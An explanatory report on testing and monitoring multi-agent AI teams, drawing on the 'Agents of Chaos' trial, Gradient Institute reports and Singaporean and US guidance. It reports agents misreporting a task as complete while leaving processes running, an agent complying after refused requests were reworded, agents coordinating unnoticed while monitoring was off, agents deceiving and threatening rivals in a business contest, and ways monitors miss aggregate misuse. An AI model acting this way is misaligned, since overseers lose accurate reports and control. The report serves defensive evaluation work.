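The best-known loop in the trial was much shorter than first reported. A researcher told two agents, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The original version of *Agents of Chaos* (2026) stated that the exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The later version, which links to the logs, gives its length as about one hour on 8 February and omits the token count.

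The original figures were already odd, because 60,000 tokens over nine days is about 280 an hour, which is very little for two agents in continuous conversation. The Agents of Chaos project now has a public page, *Suggestions*, for errors found by checking the paper against its logs.

The corrected account shows that the agents ended the exchange themselves, although their instructions gave it no end point and each reply was supposed to invite another. A nine-day exchange would have suggested that they couldn't stop without a person. The agents also designed a protocol for coordinating agents during the exchange, whereas the repetitive conversations between models described earlier mostly had no task.

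Two related incidents were also less alarming than they looked. In an earlier test, the agents appeared to be stuck in a loop, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. In another, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself, but corrected the mistake within about six minutes.

The programs that agents left running are more worrying. When a researcher asked the agent Ash to keep checking a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced that the set-up was complete. A monitor that checked only the chat would have shown the task as finished, even though both programs were still running.

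### Two agents, one doubtful signal

In another case, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and warning that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents correctly suspected a trick. They asked for confirmation through the owner's chat account, one of the accounts the email said was compromised, and accepted the reply "I am still me, your creator" as proof.

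This is circular verification, because the check relies on the very thing in doubt. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the account has been stolen. An impostor would confirm being the owner just as readily as the real owner would, so the reply leaves the chance at 5%. A check through a separate route could do better. If the owner passes it 95% of the time and an impostor 5% of the time, a pass lowers the chance of theft to

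(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.3%.

Doug and Mira then treated each other's agreement as further confirmation. But both relied on the same chat account, so the second opinion added almost nothing. Running them on different models with independent errors would not fix this if both still used that account for the check.

The agents had few alternatives, since they could reach their owner only through services that might have been compromised. They also rejected the researcher's other forms of proof because the sender controlled them. That was sensible here, but it would have shut out a real owner who had lost access. Agreeing in advance on a separate way to confirm the owner's identity would have solved both problems.

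Language-model agents have some protection against unreliable teammates. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested teams in which some members might send false or contradictory messages, and found that language-model agents were more reliable than traditional software agents. This protection depends on honest members having a reliable source to check messages against. Doug and Mira were both honest, but they checked the warning against the same doubtful source.

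### One failure, many attempts

Shapira and colleagues set out to find vulnerabilities, not to measure how often they cause failures. One documented case proves that a failure is possible in that set-up, but it doesn't show how often the failure would occur, and the researchers didn't record all of their unsuccessful attempts.

Agents of Chaos' *Memory Dashboard* (2026) covers 335 sessions by three agents over 22 days. Dividing failures by sessions wouldn't give a meaningful rate, because most sessions didn't contain a comparable attempt and the researchers kept changing their approach. In the editable-rules case, the agent refused about half the time, but the outsider reworded each refused request until the agent complied. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, the probability that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The failure rate per request can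 therefore be much lower than the failure rate per determined attacker.

The 14 refusals do not show that failures are rare. Even if the variations had been independent tests, a true failure rate of 19% would produce 14 refusals in a row about 5% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 independent tests without a failure. The variations were related to one another, so they provide less evidence than independent tests would.

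Repeated fault injection can measure a failure rate, but only for the faults, tasks and team that the tester chose. It will miss failures that nobody thought to inject, such as an agent mistaking its own messages for another agent's. Open-ended trials like *Agents of Chaos* are better at finding such failures, which testers can then reproduce and count.

### Would a well-built system do better?

*Agents of Chaos* deliberately placed few restrictions on its agents. They could run any command on their machines, some with administrator rights, and rewrite their own instructions. OpenClaw's security advice is to keep untrusted people out of an agent's communication channels, but the researchers let outsiders talk to the agents directly.

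Ordinary precautions would make several of the failures much harder to reproduce. An agent without permission to change its email settings can't destroy them, and a time limit would stop a forgotten background program. Fixed rules can work well when the problem is easy to define, as with MetaGPT's filters for repeated messages.

Other failures depend less on permissions. Shapira and colleagues argue that a language model can't reliably separate instructions from information because it receives both as text, so a hostile message may still influence an agent in a more secure system, though strict permissions would limit what the agent could then do. Circular verification could also happen under strict permissions, since an agent with very few rights can still confirm a claim through the wrong account.

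Loose set-ups can also hide problems. OpenClaw's scheduled tasks often failed until an upgrade on 10 February, and people started most of the agents' actions throughout the trial. Agents that worked more reliably on their own might have had more chances to pass errors to one another before anyone noticed. Repeating each case many times with recommended permissions and working schedules would show which failures came from the set-up and which from the agents.

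## What field tests and monitoring should cover

Published experiments show which failures a company should look for, but not how often its own team of agents will fail. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute warned in a 2025 report that even a new tool or a change in instructions effectively creates a different agent. The company therefore has to test the agents with the same models, instructions, memory and safeguards it will deploy. In their 2026 report, they add that it should test the agents together, over many rounds of interaction, because some failures take time to emerge and spread.

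### From a sandbox to real work

The 2025 report recommends four stages. Testers start with simplified simulations, then put the whole team in a sandbox, a sealed copy of its working environment where mistakes have no outside effect. The third stage is a pilot, in which the team does a limited amount of real work with extra safeguards. The fourth is full deployment with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous stage, testers should find out why before continuing.

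A simulation leaves out much of the real work, so Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying its failure rate by a safety factor. With a factor of 3, a 2% failure rate in simulation becomes an estimated 6% in use. The size of the factor is a matter of judgement. If the simulation produces no failures, the estimate would be zero whatever the factor, so the tester should instead multiply the highest failure rate that the runs can't rule out. After 300 runs without a failure, that rate is about 1%, so the same factor gives an estimate of 3%.

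Singapore's Government Technology Agency introduced coding assistants in stages, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, the country's digital and media regulator. From October 2025, only the agency's own staff could use them, only on lower-risk systems and only with built-in tools, while the agency prepared central logging for a wider release. A company could limit a team of agents in the same ways. It should also limit the number of agents and how long they run, then relax one limit at a time. If a pilot grows from 5 agents to 20 in the same week that people stop approving the agents' messages, it will be hard to tell which change caused a new failure.

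Reid and colleagues point out that the extra supervision in a pilot may hide coordination problems that appear once supervision is reduced. The last part of a pilot should therefore have only as much supervision as the team will get in normal use, with strict permissions to limit the damage the agents can do.

The tester also has to decide which agents to include in the test. A company may test its three sales agents together, but a customer may send a fourth agent to negotiate with them, with instructions the company can't see. The sandbox for such a team should include outside agents, some of them unhelpful.

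Tests should also cover shutting the team down. Workers can keep running after the orchestrator that started them shuts down, so Reid and colleagues want a shutdown to reach every agent below the orchestrator. A tester can stop the orchestrator mid-job and list everything still running a minute later.

### Checking results against the original request

A team can fail even when every agent seems to complete its own part. In an example from the 2026 report, a contractor asks a company's chatbot to arrange a trip to a conference in Sydney. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without a departure city or class of travel. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. The booking goes through, so the log shows a completed task.

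Reid and colleagues recommend replacing such free text with a form. If the departure airport field is empty, the booking agent stops and asks. But a form covers only the details its designer thought of, and an agent may fill an empty field with a guess.

They also recommend checking the final result against the user's original request. The request has to be stored where the agents can't edit it, and the checker should see it without the team's summaries, which may contain the mistake. In the Sydney example, this check would catch a wrong date or a hotel far from the venue. It would miss the wrong airport because the contractor never mentioned one. Only the contractor or the company's staff records could supply the right airport.

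### Shared facts and files

When a team works from shared notes for weeks, a check at the end comes too late, because the team's shared facts and terms can drift from reality even if each agent reasons sensibly from the information it has. Reid and colleagues recommend regularly re-checking shared facts against an outside source. They also recommend recording who created each shared file and on what evidence, so that agents can give more weight to verified files.

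A team should re-check a fact more often if it relies on that fact heavily. If errors enter at random times and a check runs once a day, a false entry circulates for 12 hours on average. Ten agents that each read it once an hour will use it about 120 times in that period, compared with about 20 times if the check runs every four hours. An agent should also check the facts again before an action that nobody can undo, such as a payment, even if the last check was recent.

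The software that stores the files should record where each one came from, because an agent that invents a contact list, as one did in the AI Village, can also invent a source for it. Reid and colleagues note that using models from different companies did not stop the false belief from spreading there.

### A signal and a test for each failure

Most of the failures described so far leave signs in the logs, and a tester can try to provoke each of them in a sandbox.

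| Failure | Signal in the logs | Test that provokes it |
|---|---|---|
| Looping | Messages or tool calls repeat while the work stays the same | Leave the team running after it has finished its task |
| Role loss | An agent makes offers, decisions or tool calls that belong to another role | Prolong a negotiation, then have the other side ask for a confirmation |
| Duplicated work | Two agents claim the same task or create files with the same purpose | Start several identical agents at once on a job with an obvious first step |
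| Unshared information | A fact reaches one agent but appears in none of its messages | Divide the facts so that no agent can find the answer alone |
| Shared false belief | Several agents repeat a claim that traces back to one unsupported message | Plant a harmless false fact in a shared file, correct it later, and see whether the correction lasts |
| Conflict | Agents undo each other's changes or stop each other's programs | Give two agents instructions that they can't both carry out |
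| Slow decline | Scores on repeated tasks fall, while a fresh team's scores do not | Give copies of the team the same tasks at regular intervals |

These tests add to fault injection, and several of them need no fault at all.

None of the signals proves that something is wrong. An agent waiting for a slow program may have good reason to check it fifty times, and two agents may write similar code because somebody asked for two versions. IMDA proposes matching the response to the risk in the first version of its framework. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may pause the agent until a person has reviewed the alert.

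Failures to share information are particularly hard to detect because they leave no message to check. Testers can ask each agent about the current goal, the deadline and the main facts, then compare the answers. They should question a saved copy of the team, since the questions could remind a working agent of something it had lost track of. An agent that answers correctly may still not act on that information. Reid and colleagues caution that an agent's account of its own reasoning may not match how it reaches its decisions.

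### When the usual figures look normal

Operators commonly track response time and completion rate, the share of tasks a team finishes. Both can remain steady while the work gets worse. The completion rate often relies on the agents' own reports that a task is finished, and a language model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong. Response time depends mostly on how much the agents write and how fast their tools are, so an agent that stops checking its sources may even get faster.

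Suppose a team completes 980 of the 1,000 tasks it receives each week. At first 8% of the completed tasks are wrong, and two months later 20% are. Wrong results have risen from about 78 to 196 a week, but the completion rate is still 98%. If customers report one wrong result in ten, complaints rise from about 8 to 20 a week, which a manager could easily attribute to a busy month.

*ADE-PRF* (Liu, 2026) describes this gap and proposes a system to close it, which was developed at the company where Liu works. The system combines 20 measurements into a health score out of 100 and predicts the score eight hours ahead. In a 15-day trial with six agents that ran independently, 99.65% of the predictions were within ten points of the actual score. But the trial included only two episodes of degradation, so most of the predictions were for agents whose condition was changing little. The best method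 predicted the direction of change correctly 76.8% of the time, which is no better than always predicting a fall, because the score fell in 76.8% of cases. The trial therefore offers little evidence that the system can warn of a decline.

Probe tasks measure quality more directly. A probe task has a known answer, and the tester gives it to the team repeatedly, for example on days 1, 4, 7 and 14. A program can grade the answers, so no model has to judge them. The tasks should require handoffs. They should also depend on facts from the team's own project, because a model can answer general questions from its training even if the team's memory is full of errors.

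On each test day, the tester saves the team's memories and files and gives the probes to a copy of the team, so the working team loses no time and can't learn the answers. A fresh team with a short briefing, as in the earlier comparison of fresh and aged agents, gets the same probes on the same day. The figures below are invented to show how to read the results.

| | Day 1 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
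| Copy of the working team | 90% | 78% |
| Fresh team | 90% | 87% |

The working team's score fell by 12 points and the fresh team's fell by 3. The fresh team had no history, so its fall must have come from something else, such as an updated model, a broken tool or chance. The working team's history could explain the remaining drop of about 9 points. Without the fresh team, the tester might have blamed the memory for a problem with a tool, or missed a real decline because a better model had offset it.

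Probes test only the kinds of work they contain. If a team's real tasks change, its probes need to change too. The tester then has to run the old and new sets side by side once to keep the scores comparable.

### How many runs are enough

A run without failures is reassuring, but only up to a point. If a team fails with probability p in each of n independent runs, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the runs can't rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, is the one for which

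(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or roughly p = 3/n.

If a team of agents completes 300 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 10% after 30 runs without a failure, and 26% after 10.

Comparing two conditions, such as a new team and an aged one, takes more runs. For success rates p₁ and p₂, each condition needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

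runs. The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs in each condition |
|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | about 60 |
| 90% and 80% | about 200 |
| 90% and 85% | about 680 |
| 90% and 88% | about 3,800 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. With 20 runs in each condition, a tester would detect a fall from 90% to 80% about one time in seven.

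Using the same tasks in both conditions helps because easy tasks usually stay easy, so fewer results change by chance. If 12% of tasks go from success to failure between day 1 and day 14, and 2% go the other way, running about 110 tasks once on each day is enough to detect the 10-point fall in the success rate.

Trials that last weeks would be very expensive to repeat this many times. Comparing two team designs with 200 two-week runs each would cost about $8 million if each of the 400 runs cost as much as Anthropic's two-week compiler project, which came to just under $20,000.

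One team that completes 300 tasks in two weeks is no substitute for 300 runs, because a single false note in its memory can spoil many tasks. The formula that gave the effective number of judges applies here too. If the results of tasks within a team correlate at 0.05, then 300 tasks from one team are worth

300 / (1 + 299 × 0.05) ≈ 19

independent runs. Even a perfect record would leave a failure rate of about 15% possible. The same 300 tasks spread over ten teams are worth about 122 independent runs, and over thirty teams about 207. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore generally prefer more teams to more tasks per team. Making many copies of one saved team doesn't get around this, since they show precisely how that team performs but not whether another would have developed the same problems.

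A few long trials are still worth running, mainly to discover failures. If a problem affects one team in ten, ten long trials have a 65% chance of revealing it. The tester can then try to reproduce it in many short tests that start from a state saved just before the problem began.

Frequent testing makes false alarms more likely. If a tester compares a team with its first-day score every week and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, the risk of at least one over ten weeks could reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Repeating the test with new tasks before acting on a worrying result avoids most of these false alarms.

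All of these calculations also assume that the runs are separate. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced that agents running on Mythos 5 had interacted across evaluation runs (Anderson, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*). If the agents in one run can affect the next, 300 runs may provide far less evidence than they seem to. Testers should give each run its own accounts and storage, and check afterwards that nothing passed between runs.

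### What a monitor can miss

Many monitors check each agent's log separately. Twenty agents may each stay within a limit of 100 requests a minute but together overwhelm a service that can handle 1,000, and no individual log will show a violation. The same weakness makes deliberate misuse harder to spot. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group divided a spying campaign into tasks that each looked harmless. Anderson describes how, in 2026, agents that were meant to work separately coordinated unnoticed during tests for which OpenAI had switched off its monitoring systems.

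A monitor for a team has to combine the agents' logs. If every message and tool call carries its job number, a program can add up the agents' requests and map who sends what to whom. Reid and colleagues recommend such a map for human overseers. A new connection between two agents that had no reason to communicate would stand out, although the map covers only the channels the company records.

Another language model usually does the job of reading everything a team writes. That model may make the same errors as the team, and then it approves the results that most need correcting. Anderson recommends that monitors always be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from a different family. The experiments on correlated errors suggest that this helps, but that many of the shared errors remain.

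A judge's mistakes can also conceal a decline. Suppose a judge rejects 70% of a team's wrong results and 5% of its right ones. When 10% of the results are wrong, it rejects

0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 11.5%

of them all. Over the next month, the share of wrong results doubles to 20%, but many of the new errors rest on a false belief that the judge finds plausible, so it now catches only 40% of wrong results. It rejects

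0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 12%.

The team makes twice as many errors, but the rejection rate has barely moved. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues advise comparing a judge's verdicts with people's on a representative sample, and repeating the comparison whenever the tasks, the models or the team's structure change. For a team that runs for weeks, the example is a reason to also repeat it on a schedule, even if nobody has changed anything.

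Developers should also keep a monitor's scores out of the agents' training. If agents are rewarded for a clean report, they may learn to hide problems instead of avoiding them. Reid and colleagues warn of this in their 2026 report, and Anderson adds that the pressure to hide problems remains as long as the bad behaviour itself earns a high reward.

### Testing the people who review the work

Human reviewers can catch errors that a judge shares with the team, but only if they have enough time. Suppose a team makes 10,000 handoffs a day and 50 of them are faulty. A monitor that catches 80% of the faults and wrongly flags 2% of the sound handoffs produces 40 real alerts and 199 false ones. At three minutes each, the alerts take about 12 hours to review, which is more than one reviewer can do in a workday. Because five in six alerts are false, the reviewer may also soon start dismissing them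 unread.

Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When alerts exceed that limit, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Automatic rules can handle actions that are low-risk and easy to reverse, which leaves reviewers more time for the rest.

The latest version of Singapore's framework suggests monitoring how quickly reviewers respond and how often they overrule the agents. These figures are easy to collect but ambiguous. If a reviewer approves 99% of requests within ten seconds, the agents may be excellent, or the reviewer may have stopped reading the requests.

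Planted errors can distinguish between the two explanations. The tester adds known mistakes to the queue and counts how many the reviewers catch, as Reid and colleagues propose. Suppose reviewers catch 42 of 60 planted errors (70%) during normal work and 57 of 60 similar errors (95%) with unlimited time. The 25-point gap suggests the workload is the main problem. If they had caught only 70% with unlimited time too, they would need better training or clearer information instead.

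With 60 planted errors, the margin of error on the 70% is about 12 points, and a handful would give too imprecise an estimate to be useful. Planting all 60 in one day could make reviewers unusually alert, so spreading them over several weeks keeps the test closer to normal work. The software must also block a planted action if a reviewer approves it, or the test could cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

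Catching a bad result is easier than finding its cause. For a team of agents that plans a factory's supplies, the 2025 report suggests planting one wrong figure in the sales forecast, showing a manager the absurd orders that result, and timing how long the manager takes to trace them back to the figure. If this takes two days, the logs are not much use in an emergency, however complete they are.

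### What official guidance covers

Singapore's framework gives the most direct advice on teams of agents among the government documents discussed here. IMDA tells companies to test agents both individually and together, in realistic conditions, and to repeat the tests with small variations. It warns that poor coordination may appear only over time, so testing has to continue after deployment. Version 1.5, from May 2026, draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. But its testing advice sets no number of runs or minimum duration, so a company could follow it by running five short tests. In January 2026, the digital ministry (MDDI) announced in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* that IMDA was also developing separate guidelines for testing agents.

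The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has concentrated on finding out what is missing. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six categories:

- whether the system still works as intended
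- whether its infrastructure provides a steady service
- how people interact with it
- whether it is secure
- whether it complies with rules
- what wider effects it has on people

The first two categories correspond to quality and response time, so a company that monitors only its infrastructure can miss a decline in quality. Participants reported that monitoring lacks trusted standards and that it is unclear what to do when a monitor finds something odd. One called recording uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". The sample sizes above show why it matters, since a 90% success rate is much less certain after 10 runs than after 1,000. Rao and colleagues also note that monitoring can threaten privacy. This is a particular problem for teams of agents because their messages may copy a customer's details into many logs.

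In January 2026, NIST asked for information on agent systems, noting that these may contain several agents and run with little or no human oversight (NIST, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury reported that NIST was still inviting finance, health care and education organisations to describe their difficulties that spring, and that guidance might follow.

The UK AI Security Institute's finding about Mythos 5 concerns agents that should have had no contact, whereas the Singaporean advice mostly concerns agents that a company has deliberately connected. A test plan needs to cover both cases, because a company may create a team of agents without meaning to.

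### Team tests in developers' system cards

Developers often release a model with a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. When Anderson reviewed these cards in late August 2026, they contained very little about teams of agents. The card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had some basic tests of what several agents can do together. The only other team test Anderson found in any card was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

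In Vending Bench Arena, Claude agents lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of the training for Opus 4.8. Developers can therefore use a multi-agent test to find and correct a fault in a model. But a contest between rivals can't show whether agents share information, divide work sensibly or remain reliable as partners.

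A more useful card would report how copies of the model perform together and with other companies' models, compared with a single agent on the same budget. It would also give the number and length of the runs, and the results of the same probe tasks early and late in each run. The developer is well placed to run these tests because it can afford more runs than most of its customers and can change the model if the results are bad.

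Even then, the results would apply only to the developer's own instructions, tools and memory system. In the ageing benchmark, the same model held up well with one memory system and badly with another. A company that buys the model and adds its own memory system has to run the probe tasks again.
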